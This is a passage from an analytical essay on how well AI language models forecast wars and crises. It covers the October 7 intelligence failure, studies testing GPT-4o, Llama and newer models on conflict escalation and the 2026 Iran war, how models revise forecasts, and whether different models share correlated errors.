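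Israel received five more warning signs on the last evening and night before the attack, according to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*. Officers found a plausible explanation for each, usually that something similar had happened before. For example, 45 SIM cards were activated in Gaza, starting on the evening of 5 October. At 3:03 a.m. on the 7th, the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, told other agencies that this and other signs could point to an attack. But its agents gave the SIM cards little weight because a similar number had been activated at the same time a year earlier.

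The dismissal looks foolish now, but some invented numbers show why it was tempting. Suppose a mass attack comes on one night in 5,000 (about once in 14 years) and that a burst of SIM activations always precedes it. Suppose such a burst also happens on one ordinary night a year. The chance that a given burst means an attack is then:

0.0002 ÷ (0.0002 + 0.0027) = 0.07

An analyst who dismissed every burst would be correct about 14 times in 15. But a 7% chance of a massacre is a strong reason to wake the soldiers, and acting on every burst would add only about one alert a year. The analysts may have made a defensible estimate that led to an indefensible decision. Commanders also feared that visible preparations would show Hamas that Israel was watching its communications, so they left the Gaza Division's readiness unchanged.

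### What the inquiries concluded

The official investigators agree that Israel had enough information. An expert committee under Sami Turgeman, a retired general, reviewed 25 of the military's own investigations and reported in November 2025 that a lack of intelligence did not cause the surprise. According to Israel National News, the committee named six causes, including a misunderstanding of Hamas, neglect of the Jericho Wall plan and poor decisions on the final night. It also judged a few of the investigations unsatisfactory.

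Hanauer and Connell blame leaders more than analysts. They argue that politicians gave priority to Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank, so the agencies moved resources away from Gaza, and commanders then rejected the reports they did receive. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) cites Robert Jervis's more forgiving view that surprise is routine because hiding is usually easier than detecting. That view fits this attack less well, because Israel already had Hamas's plan.

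All these accounts list warnings that came true. A fair judgment of the analysts would also need the warnings about Gaza that came to nothing, and no published inquiry seems to count them. The Israeli government has still not set up an independent state commission, as Helm (2026) notes in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*

### What an AI forecaster could have read

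Some of the evidence was public. On 12 September 2023 Hamas posted a video of fighters blasting through a copy of the border gate and storming a mock Israeli town (Los Angeles Times, *Hamas practiced in plain sight*, 2023). Hamas had held the exercise every December since 2020 but held it almost four months early in 2023. The previous exercises had not led to an invasion, so the video was weak evidence on its own.

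The frequency of past wars also suggested a low probability. Israel and Hamas fought four wars in the 196 months between Hamas's takeover of Gaza in June 2007 and the attack, a rate of about 2% a month, and none of them began with a mass ground assault. Officials' public statements were reassuring too. On 29 September the American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the Middle East was quieter than it had been in two decades. An AI forecaster with only public sources would probably have given a major war in October a probability of a few percent. That forecast would have scored badly for that month but would not have been unreasonable.

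### A test of two language models

As with Iraq, nobody can fairly test a current model on the attack itself. The closest evidence comes from *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026), by Poli Nemkova, a computer scientist at the University of North Texas. The paper tested two models released in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3, on 22 countries over 74 months, from January 2020 to February 2026. For each country and month, the model had to say whether deaths from armed conflict over 30 days would exceed 130% of their recent level. It received only the country's name and the period. The death counts came from ACLED, a database of political violence.

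Nemkova compared the models with a logistic regression, a standard statistical method that turns several numbers into a probability. Its eleven inputs summarised the violence of the preceding 30 days, such as the number of deaths and whether violence was rising, and did not identify the country. Nemkova trained the regression on each country's first 44 months, then scored it and the models on the last 30 months, which contained 660 cases, including 132 escalations (20%).

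The main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that were right) with recall (the share of escalations that a forecaster caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better, the regression scored 0.402 and Llama 0.374. GPT-4o scored about a third, roughly what a forecaster would get by answering "yes" every time.

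Nemkova also grouped the countries by how many English-language news articles appeared per violent event. In the seven least-covered countries, Llama answered "yes" in all 210 cases. In the four most-covered countries (Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland), GPT-4o answered "no" in all 120 cases, so it missed all five escalations there, four in Iran and one in Israel in October 2023. Nemkova concludes that the models categorize conflict rather than forecast it.

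### Rare events and false alarms

Five escalations in 120 cases is a base rate of about 4%. The table shows each method's results in the four most-covered countries, with counts calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Method | Alarms | Escalations caught (of 5) | False alarms | Correct answers (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, or anyone who always answers "no" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 115 (96%) |
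| Regression | 22 | 5 | 17 | 103 (86%) |
| "Yes" if deaths have just risen by more than 30% | 21 | 3 | 18 | 100 (83%) |
| Llama | 35 | 2 | 33 | 84 (70%) |
| Always "yes" | 120 | 5 | 115 | 5 (4%) |

Although GPT-4o had the most correct answers, it would have been useless as a warning system. The regression was right less often but caught every escalation, and 5 of its 22 alarms were correct, a precision of 0.227. Acting on its alarms would be worthwhile if preparing for a real escalation prevented more than 3.4 times the harm caused by a false alarm (17 false alarms ÷ 5 correct ones).

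The regression's result is unlikely to be luck. Even if all 22 alarms fell in Iran and Israel, the two countries with escalations, placing them at random over those 60 months would catch all five escalations only about one time in 200. But the regression did not predict a Hamas invasion. If the recent level was ten deaths, fourteen would count as an escalation, and an alarm does not distinguish fourteen deaths from a thousand.

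Llama was right about Israel in October 2023 only because it answered "yes" for Israel in all 30 months. Its training data may also have covered the war, since Meta gives the model's knowledge cutoff as December 2023. Nemkova did not separate the months before the models' cutoffs from those after.

The regression also had the advantage of a lower threshold for answering "yes". Only 178 of its 968 training cases were escalations, but Nemkova gave escalations and quiet months equal total weight in training, so it answered "yes" whenever it put the chance above roughly 18%. Someone who takes a yes-or-no question literally answers "yes" only when the chance is above 50%. A forecaster who correctly gave Israel a 4% chance every month would have answered "no" 30 times, as GPT-4o did, and so would a forecaster who thought war there impossible.

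Even the Brier score (lower is better) would barely separate a constant forecast of 4% from a constant 0%. Over the 120 cases, the first scores 0.040 and the second 0.042. Forecasting 23% in the regression's 22 alarm months and 0% in the rest would have scored 0.032, although nobody could have known the 23% in advance.

### Whether the models sort countries into types

Nemkova's results for each country allow a closer test of the claim that the models categorise. GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 30 months for 14 of the 22 countries and varied its answers for the other eight.

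| GPT-4o's answers | Countries | Cases | Escalations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | Burkina Faso, Haiti, Mali, Myanmar, Sudan | 150 | 40 (27%) |
| Always "no" | Belarus, Colombia, Ethiopia, Iran, Israel, Lebanon, Mexico, Poland, Syria | 270 | 35 (13%) |
| "Yes" in the mixed countries | Central African Republic, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Nigeria, Palestine, Somalia, South Sudan, Ukraine, Yemen | 123 | 28 (23%) |
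| "No" in the mixed countries | The same eight | 117 | 29 (25%) |

In countries where GPT-4o changed its answer from month to month, the "yes" months were no more violent than the "no" months, which supports Nemkova's claim. GPT-4o's sorting of countries had some value, because those that always got "yes" escalated twice as often as those that always got "no". But much of that gap comes from Belarus, Mexico and Poland, which had no escalations.

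Sorting is also a sensible approach with so little information. Someone who knows only a country's name and a future date has no reason to give one month a different answer from the next. The regression had data on the previous month's violence, which the models lacked, so its better score does not show that the models reason badly.

Nemkova tried to close this gap by telling the models how many violent events had occurred in each of the three months before the regression's 30-day window. This helped in the four most-covered countries. GPT-4o raised 27 alarms and caught three of Iran's four escalations but still missed Israel's. Llama's alarms for Israel fell from 30 to 11, and it still flagged October 2023. In the other 18 countries, the counts lowered both models' F1 scores. Among the least-covered countries, only 8 of GPT-4o's 43 alarms were correct (19%), worse than picking months at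 random (25%).

Nemkova's conclusion that the models cannot interpret the data goes too far. The question was about deaths, but the models were given only the number of events, while the regression also had the number of deaths. Some of the drop in performance also comes from the scoring. Among the least-covered countries, Llama's precision rose from 0.25 to 0.30 when it had the event counts, slightly above the regression's, but its F1 score fell because it no longer answered "yes" to everything.

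A follow-up study, *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (Nemkova and Indukuri, 2026), provides better evidence. It gave the same two models much fuller data on Ethiopia, Myanmar, Somalia, Sudan and Ukraine, including deaths and the forecasts of two statistical models, and asked whether deaths would rise by more than 30% over the next 14 days. Deaths rose that much in 65 of the 310 cases, and GPT-4o predicted one of those 65. In the first study, however, it had answered "yes" for Myanmar and Sudan every month, so "categorize" overstates how fixed its view of a country was.

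Asking GPT-4o to review its own uncertainty before answering raised the number of escalations it caught from 1 to 23, and its F1 score from 0.028 to 0.272. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 0.347. About 22% of GPT-4o's "yes" answers were correct, compared with the 21% of all cases that were escalations. The prompt made the model answer "yes" more often without making it noticeably better at telling which cases would escalate.

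Nemkova and Indukuri also converted Llama's stated confidence into calibrated probabilities, which had a Brier score of 0.165 or 0.166 under every prompt they tried. Assigning the base rate of 21% to all 310 cases gives a score of 0.166. This comparison comes closest to testing the probabilities behind Llama's answers, and it suggests that Llama could barely tell dangerous periods from quiet ones, even with good data.

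### Whether news coverage explains the errors

Models learn about countries from what people write about them, so uneven coverage could plausibly cause errors. Between 2020 and 2026 there were 63.9 English-language articles for each violent event in Israel and 0.29 for each one in Myanmar. A model that has read little about Myanmar except that it is at war might therefore answer "yes" every time.

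Nemkova's measure of coverage divides articles by violent events, so a peaceful country can count as heavily covered because it has little violence. Poland and Belarus are in the top group. Neither had an escalation in the test period, so GPT-4o's 60 "no" answers for them were all correct. Ukraine had 1.1 million articles, more than any other country, but falls in the middle group because it also had the most violence. Coverage also cannot explain why Llama always answered "yes" for Israel and GPT-4o always answered "no". Nemkova acknowledges that the study cannot establish the cause, since neither company has published its model's training data.

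For forecasting the October 2023 attack, the content of news coverage probably mattered more than the amount. Israel had more articles per violent event than any other country in the study, but reporters could not see the Jericho Wall plan or the sergeant's emails. More articles would mostly have repeated the official view that Hamas was deterred.

### What newer systems could add

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are far weaker than the models available in late 2026, and Nemkova warns that models trained to reason at length may behave differently. Nobody appears to have repeated the 22-country test with them.

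*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) comes nearest. It describes a system that searches the web before forecasting. The test questions included 40 from ForecastBench, a public benchmark for forecasters, that were based on ACLED data. Half asked whether some type of violence in a country would rise above its usual level over 30 days, and the answer was yes for 5 of those 20. The other half asked about extreme jumps, such as a more than tenfold rise in deaths in Finland, and the answer was always no. Answering "no" to all 40 would have been right 35 times.

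Five escalations are too few to tell a good warning system from a lucky one. At the 4% rate in Nemkova's four most-covered countries, collecting 50 escalations would take 1,200 cases, or 100 countries followed for a year. Researchers would also need to record probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers.

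## The Iran war of 2026, forecast as it happened

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at American bases and at neighbouring Gulf states. Within days, ships had almost stopped using the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil.

This war is a cleaner test of AI forecasters than the earlier cases because several leading models had finished training before it began. Their training data could not reveal what happened, so researchers did not have to tell them to ignore what they had learned about it. Forecasting groups and prediction markets also published dated probabilities before and during the war.

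### How the war went

The first phase of fighting lasted five to six weeks. The two sides began a two-week truce in early April, but S&P Global's *Geopolitical Risk Brief* (2026) reports that talks in Pakistan ended on 12 April without an agreement and that an American blockade began the next day. In June the two governments reached an interim deal that allowed 60 days for negotiation. Fighting resumed later that month, paused, and started again in July with American airstrikes, according to NUS Middle East Institute's *Your Weekly Digest* (2026).

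On 17 August, bettors on the prediction market Kalshi gave the strait a 33% chance of reopening by the end of the year (Econbrowser, 2026). A forecast that the heavy fighting would stop within weeks was about right, but one that the crisis would be over by summer was wrong.

### Five models and 42 questions

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 on the first week of the war. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, partly by asking five people in the Middle East which events they remembered most vividly. For each moment they wrote three to five questions with checkable answers, 42 in all. They gave the models news articles from 12 outlets dated before that moment, rising from 158 articles for the first moment to 1,787 for the last. Each model answered each question once,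 ending its answer with a probability.

The researchers counted an event as having happened if it occurred by the time they wrote the paper in mid-March. They scored each answer as one minus the gap between the probability and the outcome, so giving 80% to an event that happened scored 0.8. Always answering 50% would score 0.5, and the models averaged 0.72.

| Theme | Questions | Example | Average score |
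|---|---|---|---|
| Economic shocks | 9 | Will gas prices rise after Qatar halts production? | 0.79 |
| Outbreak of the war | 13 | Will Iran retaliate? | 0.74 |
| Spread to new countries and targets | 13 | Will Britain join the war directly? | 0.67 |
| Political signals | 7 | Will Iran's new leaders escalate or negotiate? | 0.67 |

Li, Li and Zhou conclude that the models reason more reliably about economics and logistics than about politics with many actors. The evidence for this is thin, because some of the economic questions were very easy. The models averaged about 0.9 on whether attacks on a refinery and a tanker could make oil prices volatile. When an economic question depended on what governments would do, such as whether international navies would escort merchant ships, four of the five models scored 0.32 or less. A single question, about whether bodies such as the EU would push for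 negotiations, also lowers the political theme's average from about 0.73 to 0.67.

The scoring method also rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance can expect a score of 0.68 for reporting 80% and 0.80 for reporting 100%. The Brier score doesn't reward exaggeration, and it can be calculated from the published results for each question. Kimi gets 0.11, Gemini and Qwen 0.12, Claude 0.13 and GPT-5.4 0.17 (lower is better). All five beat the 0.25 of someone who always answers 50%, but the study had no human group answering the same questions, so it is unclear whether these scores are good.

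The 42 questions also all concern one war over eight days, so they aren't independent tests. If the two sides had stopped shooting in the first week, a model that expected escalation would have gotten many of them wrong at once.

### Later news in the early answers

The study kept the outcome out of the models' training, but some of it seems to have reached them through the news articles. One question for 28 February asked whether Iran would retaliate for the first strikes. Claude answered 95%, citing, among other things, Iranian missile attacks on American bases in five countries and the appointment of Khamenei's son Mojtaba as supreme leader. The Council on Foreign Relations (2026) reported that Iran named him on 8 March, while Li, Li and Zhou date the appointment to 3 March. Either way, Claude must have read something written days after the date it was supposed to be forecasting from.

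Some models answered the questions after the dates assigned to their forecasts. GPT-5.4, for example, came out in early March, so it must have written its answers for 27 February later. The researchers collected the articles and then filtered them by publication date. News sites often update a page without changing its date, which would explain how later events appeared in the articles.

The other four models answered the retaliation question as if the strikes had not yet happened, and put the probability of retaliation between 80% and 90%. They may have overlooked the later material, but all five models received the same articles, so the high scores on the war's first days are weaker evidence of foresight than they seem.

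### What people forecast

Forecasters disagreed about whether the United States would attack. In the week before the war, Sentinel, which publishes weekly estimates of global risks, put the chance of an American strike before April at 66%. Sempere (2026), who writes its reports, notes that Polymarket's estimate was 20.5%. On Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, the crowd put the chance of a strike by late December at 75%. On 27 February, the day before the attack, ACLED's *Iran and the US are back on the edge of war* (2026) called the risk of war "exceptionally high". Forecasters had no confident consensus that peace would hold, so the outbreak was not a consensus error.

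By contrast, forecasters thought a severe disruption of the Strait of Hormuz was unlikely. On 27 February, Oxford Economics' *Iran and the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) gave a 45% chance that the strait would stay open without meaningful disruption and only a 5% chance of a severe disruption, in which Iran halted traffic for up to a week. Past data supported this forecast. In January, Good Judgment Open (2026) launched a question about a near-stoppage, defined as fewer than 15 tankers a day on two consecutive days. The lowest daily count in data going back to 2019 was then 26. The crowd had given the previous year's version of the question 8%, and the near-stoppage did not happen.

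After the strait closed, many forecasters expected it to reopen soon. The table compares some of their forecasts with the average forecast of the five models. The models' Brier scores are calculated from that average.

| Date (2026) | Forecaster | Event | Probability | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 23 February | Polymarket | The US strikes Iran before April | 20.5% | Yes | 0.63 |
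| About 23 February | Sentinel | The US strikes Iran before April | 66% | Yes | 0.12 |
| 27 February | Five AI models | The US strikes Iran (no deadline) | 81% | Yes | 0.04 |
| 27 February | Oxford Economics | Iran halts traffic through the strait | 5% | Yes | 0.90 |
| 28 February | Five AI models | Iran tries to disrupt shipping in the strait | 79% | Yes | 0.04 |
| 3 March | Five AI models | The US sends ground forces if the war escalates | 62% | Not by mid-March | 0.38 |
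| About 9 March | Sentinel | Traffic in the strait recovers to 75% of its pre-war level before April | 39% | No | 0.15 |
| About 9 March | Sentinel | Traffic in the strait recovers to 75% of its pre-war level before May | 61% | No | 0.37 |

The models' 81% for an American strike can't be fairly compared with the human forecasts, which look worse, because the models had several more days of news and a question with no deadline.

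The models' forecast on ground forces was probably too high. On 7 March, traders on Manifold's *What will happen relating to Iran before April 1, 2026?* gave American ground troops a 20% chance of entering Iran that month. On 24 March, the median forecaster at the Swift Centre, a British forecasting organisation, put the chance of the United States sending more than 1,000 troops by the end of May at 30% (Newport, 2026). A "yes" was more likely on the models' question, which assumed that the war would escalate and had no time limit. But the models also reasoned that American aims, such as securing nuclear material, required troops on the ground, and they seem to have underestimated the chance that the government would leave those aims unmet.

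The models did better than Oxford Economics on the strait, though they forecast after the first strikes and may have seen later news. Four of the five put the chance that Iran would try to disrupt shipping at 85% or higher, while GPT-5.4 put it at 35%. In its answer about retaliation, GPT-5.4 called a full closure less likely because it would be "highly escalatory and economically costly for Iran too". Many analysts had reasoned the same way about Russia before it invaded Ukraine. Claude put the chance of a full closure at 20% to 35%.

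A one-week closure of the strait would have very different consequences from a five-month closure, but none of the 42 questions was about how long it would stay closed. The Swift Centre's human forecasters did try to estimate this. Their median forecast was that traffic would return to normal three weeks after the fighting stopped, with a 90% chance that it would do so within eight. Nine weeks after the April truce, traffic was still at a standstill. The forecast assumed an American withdrawal or an indefinite end to military action, and the truce was neither, so the standstill does not strictly refute it.

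The wording of the question mattered as much here as it had for Kyiv. In mid-June, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will shipping traffic through the Strait of Hormuz return to normal* gave a 68% chance that traffic would be normal on at least one day before September, and this had happened by July. Traffic fell again when the fighting resumed, and in August Kalshi's bettors still thought the strait would probably not reopen that year.

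### Did the news make the models expect a short war?

Li, Li and Zhou also asked the models at each moment how and when the conflict would most probably end. The table gives their summary of the first stage of each answer, usually a pause in the heaviest fighting. The last Claude entry refers to a formal framework for peace.

| Model | 27–28 February | 1–3 March | 6 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1–4 weeks | 1–3 weeks | 2–4 weeks |
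| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2–8 weeks | 3–8 weeks | 6–12 weeks |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2–4 weeks | 4–8 weeks | 4–8 weeks |
| Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 | 2–6 weeks | 4–8 weeks | 4–8 weeks |

On 27 February all five models forecast a fairly quick and clean resolution. GPT-5.4 described the American build-up as "coercive diplomacy rather than a final decision for immediate war". By 6 March the models were describing a war of attrition that might pause within weeks but take months or years to settle. GPT-5.4 forecast "a messy, indirect, negotiated ceasefire". The truce came about five weeks after 6 March, so the models that estimated four to eight weeks were right and GPT-5.4's estimate was too short. The forecasts of a long, unsettled conflict also fit what had happened by August.

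The early optimism was inconsistent even within a single day. GPT-5.4 gave a 75% probability to American strikes and, in a separate answer, 60% to the United States preferring sanctions or diplomacy to military action. For each of the five models, the two probabilities add up to between 126% and 140%. Loose words in the questions, such as "could", may explain part of the excess over 100%, but a careful forecaster would have noticed that the two answers conflicted.

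The news may be one source of the optimism. The articles reported "progress" in US-Iran talks in Geneva, and both GPT-5.4 and Gemini relied on these reports. After the war started, President Trump said the strikes could continue for "four to five weeks". On 4 March, S&P Global's *Picture This* (2026) expected the operations to last "several weeks". The researchers also kept every outlet's version of the same story, so a single official's remark could appear many times.

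But the models drew different conclusions from the same articles. GPT-5.4 gave the shortest or joint shortest minimum at every stage, and Claude moved towards the longest. Those differences must come from the models or from chance, which cannot be ruled out because each model answered only once. The optimism they shared could come from the models or from the articles. The study cannot separate the two because it never ran the models without the news.

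Some of the models' best reasoning came from the news as well. Israel and the United States had fought Iran for 12 days in June 2025, and Iran had responded with restraint. Li, Li and Zhou credit several models with seeing that this precedent no longer applied. Claude argued that Iran had lost its fear of total war by surviving the 2025 war, but in its full answer it attributed this argument to an article in the magazine *Responsible Statecraft*. Choosing a good expert to follow is a useful skill, but Claude did not reach the conclusion independently. A forecaster that relies on such articles will share the experts' errors.

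Researchers could separate the two sources by giving the models a plain list of dated events, without quotations from officials or analysts. If the models still expected a short war, the expectation would have to come from their training. The researchers could then add the official statements, then the commentary, and record how much each changed the forecast.

### How models revise a forecast

The models' timelines lengthened without any model revising an earlier forecast. Li, Li and Zhou asked each question separately, with a fresh set of articles, so no model saw its own earlier answer. The set of articles also had a length limit, and by 6 March the oldest had dropped out. The change shows that the models' answers followed the news they were given, but not that the models can weigh new evidence against an existing estimate.

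Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) tested revision more directly in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, using a method called EvolveCast. They made 1,613 pairs, each matching a Metaculus question with news that appeared after the question opened. A model gave one probability without the news and another with it. They then compared the change with how far the Metaculus crowd had moved between the same two dates.

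They concluded that the models revised their forecasts too little and unreliably. They sorted each revision into up, down or no change, and the best model matched the crowd 35% of the time, about what random guessing would give. Asking the models directly which way the news should move the forecast, if at all, raised the best result to 49%. Giving the models all the news up to that date instead of only the latest item made the larger ones worse. Telling the models what the crowd currently thought did not help either.

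These results probably make the models look more sluggish than they are. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, but the researchers counted any movement by the crowd as a change. If the crowd rose from 62% to 64%, a model that reasonably answered 6 both times was marked wrong. In the main test, a model saw only one article's headline, while the crowd had learned everything that happened in between. *Hearsay or Fact* (2026) also points out that the main text of the EvolveCast paper never directly compares how far models and people moved, although its central claim is that the models moved too little.

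All six models in the test were also small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Three had extra training in step-by-step reasoning and matched the crowd more often than their ordinary versions, which suggests that larger reasoning models would do better still. The five models in the Iran study were more capable, but nobody appears to have run EvolveCast on them.

Newer work tries to make revision more orderly. *Hearsay or Fact* gives a model a pair of sentences, one that should make a claim more likely and one that should make it less likely, and records the probability before and after. It also describes a method, LEAP, in which the model judges only how strongly each piece of evidence points one way, and a fixed formula combines those judgments with a starting probability. The same arithmetic showed how miscounted sources could mislead an analyst of Iraq. It prevents a model from ignoring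 evidence it has already judged to be strong, but it doesn't help if the model counts five copies of one report as five pieces of evidence.

EvolveCast has a deeper limitation for studying consensus errors, because it treats the crowd's movement as correct. Yuan and colleagues chose this deliberately, since scoring each revision against the final outcome would penalize a forecaster for being reasonably unsure. But in March 2026, a model that put the chance of the strait reopening by May below Sentinel's 61% would have been closer to the truth, and a test of this kind would have marked it down for disagreeing with the crowd. Over Kyiv, by contrast, the crowd moved in the right direction but too slowly. To detect a model avoiding a consensus error, a test would need to score every revision against both the crowd at the time and the outcome, over many questions from many crises.

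## Whether different AI models make the same mistakes

Just before the Iran war, models from five companies all forecast a fairly quick and clean resolution. Someone who consulted all five would have felt more confident than someone who consulted one. That extra confidence would have been justified only if the models tended to make different mistakes.

### Why averaging helps only when errors differ

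Suppose several forecasters are equally accurate and their errors average out to zero over many questions. Call the variance of each forecaster's error s², and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two of them. If N forecasters average their forecasts, the variance of the average's error is:

s²(r + (1 − r)/N)

Averaging ten forecasters cuts the variance to a tenth if their errors are unrelated (r = 0), but doesn't reduce it at all if their errors are identical (r = 1). For values of r in between, adding forecasters reduces the variance, but never below s²r, where s² is the variance of a single forecaster's error.

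Dividing s² by this variance gives the number of independent forecasters that the average is worth. It is the same formula that showed how little several related reports on Iraq's weapons were worth. For three models with a correlation of 0.77:

1 ÷ (0.77 + 0.23 ÷ 3) = 1.18

| Correlation between errors | 3 forecasters are worth | 10 forecasters are worth | Any number is worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
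| 0 | 3 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.77 | 1.18 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| 0.96 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

The formula leaves out any bias that all the forecasters share. If each of them overestimates the chance of war by ten percentage points, their average will also be ten points too high.

Forecasting models other than language models also make correlated errors. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's combined COVID-19 forecast, which pooled forecasts from many models. Combining them reduced the error by 34%, compared with the 97% reduction expected if the models had been unbiased and their errors independent. Many of the models were closely related, including a group of 14 whose errors had an average correlation of 0.86.

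### How an information cascade works

People's errors can become correlated even when everyone reasons sensibly. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described one way this happens, the information cascade, in which people ignore their own evidence and copy what they have seen others do.

Suppose analysts announce in turn whether they expect war or peace. Both are equally likely at the start, and each analyst has one private clue that is right 70% of the time. The first two analysts have clues that point to peace, so they forecast peace. The third has a clue that points to war, but she can work out that the first two had clues pointing to peace. Two clues outweigh one, so she forecasts peace as well. The fourth knows that she would have forecast peace whatever her clue was, so he learns nothing from her forecast. He is in the same position as she was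 and also forecasts peace, as does everyone after him.

A hundred analysts now agree, but their agreement rests on two clues. When the first two clues conflict, they cancel out and the next two analysts start afresh. The chance that the cascade eventually settles on the wrong answer is:

0.3² ÷ (0.3² + 0.7²) = 0.16

If the hundred analysts had written down their clues before hearing anyone else, the majority would have been wrong less than once in ten thousand tries.

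Models that answer separately cannot start a cascade among themselves, because none of them sees the others' answers. But the articles in their training data may have been written late in a human cascade, by authors who followed earlier opinion and ignored their own evidence, and the text of such an article does not show that its author did this.

### Three models on 568 questions

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured how far models share errors by giving 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The questions had resolved between 2019 and 2025. The models saw each question's title and background and replied with a single number. An error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so a 30% forecast for an event that happened counted as −0.7.

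The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, an average of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to a single oracle with some noise, and that asking all three is barely better than asking one. Spiro estimates that together they are equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters, but at this correlation three models are equivalent to about 1.2, and 1.3 is the limit for any number of models.

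All three models also overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Their Brier scores (lower is better) were between 0.16 and 0.18, while the Metaculus crowd scored 0.084.

### Why 0.77 overstates the resemblance

The errors of two forecasters can be correlated even if they reason in completely different ways, because each error is a forecast minus the same outcome. Suppose one forecaster always answers 50% and another always answers 20%. Both errors are exactly 1 lower when an event happens than when it doesn't, so their correlation is 1.

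A more realistic case is two well-calibrated forecasters who use entirely separate information. The correlation between their errors equals their Brier score divided by the score for always giving the base rate. If 40% of events happen, the base rate scores 0.24. Two such forecasters who each score 0.17, about the same as Spiro's models, would have a correlation of:

0.17 ÷ 0.24 = 0.71

The 40% is an assumption, and Spiro's models were not well calibrated, so this is only a rough guide. But it suggests that much of the 0.77 could have arisen even if the models had shared nothing except the questions.

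Averaging would still achieve little in that case, but the models would not be redundant. If two forecasters with separate information both move from 50% to 70%, their combined evidence supports about 84%, but averaging leaves the forecast at 70%. If they rely on the same information, 70% is right. The error correlation alone can't distinguish these two situations.

Spiro compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people in a crowd, taken from earlier research. The fair comparison would be with the correlation between individual Metaculus forecasters on the same 568 questions, which Spiro does not report.

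Some outcomes had also leaked into the models' training data, since models available in 2025 were answering questions from as early as 2019. Spiro flagged 154 questions (27%) on which all three models were extremely confident and right. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78, so obvious leaks do not explain the result. This filter misses questions that leaked to only one or two models. It also removes easy questions that the models may have answered correctly without a leak, and the crowd's score worsened from 0.084 to 0.100 when the flagged questions were removed.

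### Did the models learn their biases from people?

Spiro also compared the biases of models and people by topic. The table gives the average forecast minus the share of events that happened, in percentage points. A positive number means the forecasts were too high.

| Topic | Models | Metaculus crowd, questions resolved before ChatGPT | Metaculus crowd, questions resolved after |
|---|---|---|---|
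| Economics | +8 | 0 (20 questions) | +2 (11) |
| Geopolitics | +7 | +7 (90) | −7 (19) |
| Health | +12 | −2 (34) | +17 (6) |
| Society | +17 | +13 (31) | +3 (15) |
| Technology | +25 | +25 (16) | −8 (8) |

On questions that resolved before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the crowd's pattern of bias closely resembled the models' (r = 0.87, p = 0.053). These forecasters could not have got their biases from ChatGPT, so Spiro infers that the models learned human biases from their training text.

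This is the closest anyone has come to measuring whether models inherit human forecasting errors, but the evidence is limited. The correlation is based on only five pairs of numbers, and it falls to 0.55 without technology, which had only 16 questions. The shared outcomes could also contribute to the correlation. If fewer technologies arrived on time than anyone could reasonably have expected, both people and models would look too optimistic about technology, even if neither had learned from the other.

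The geopolitics figures also provide little evidence about missed wars. On average, both the models and the crowd expected too many events, whereas most experts on Ukraine expected too few. An average over 90 questions can hide a large mistake in either direction.

Spiro then tested whether the models had influenced people. For 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release, Spiro compared the crowd's forecast before November 2022 with its forecast after the start of February 2023. The crowd had moved slightly towards the models' answers, but the models had no detectable effect once Spiro accounted for the crowd moving towards the eventual outcome.

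The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size. Few forecasters may have been consulting ChatGPT two months after its release, and Spiro measured the models' pull with newer models than those forecasters could have used.

### Newer models

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 113 yes-or-no questions that resolved between May and July 2025. The researchers, who work at Mantic, a London company that builds AI forecasters, measured how far apart the models' probabilities were instead of correlating their errors. This avoids the problem of the shared outcome. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave similar forecasts. The forecasts of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, differed more from these, as did those of an open model that Mantic had trained on other forecasting questions.

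The researchers gathered the evidence for each question in advance, so the models probably read much the same material. Some of the resemblance may come from the evidence rather than from the models.

Agreement was even stronger in a live test on share prices. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, collected daily advice from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks from February to November 2026. When all three models rated the same stock, they unanimously advised buying 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% of the time after the market had fallen. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, making the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent ones. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% that Zhang calculates for three equally accurate but independent models.

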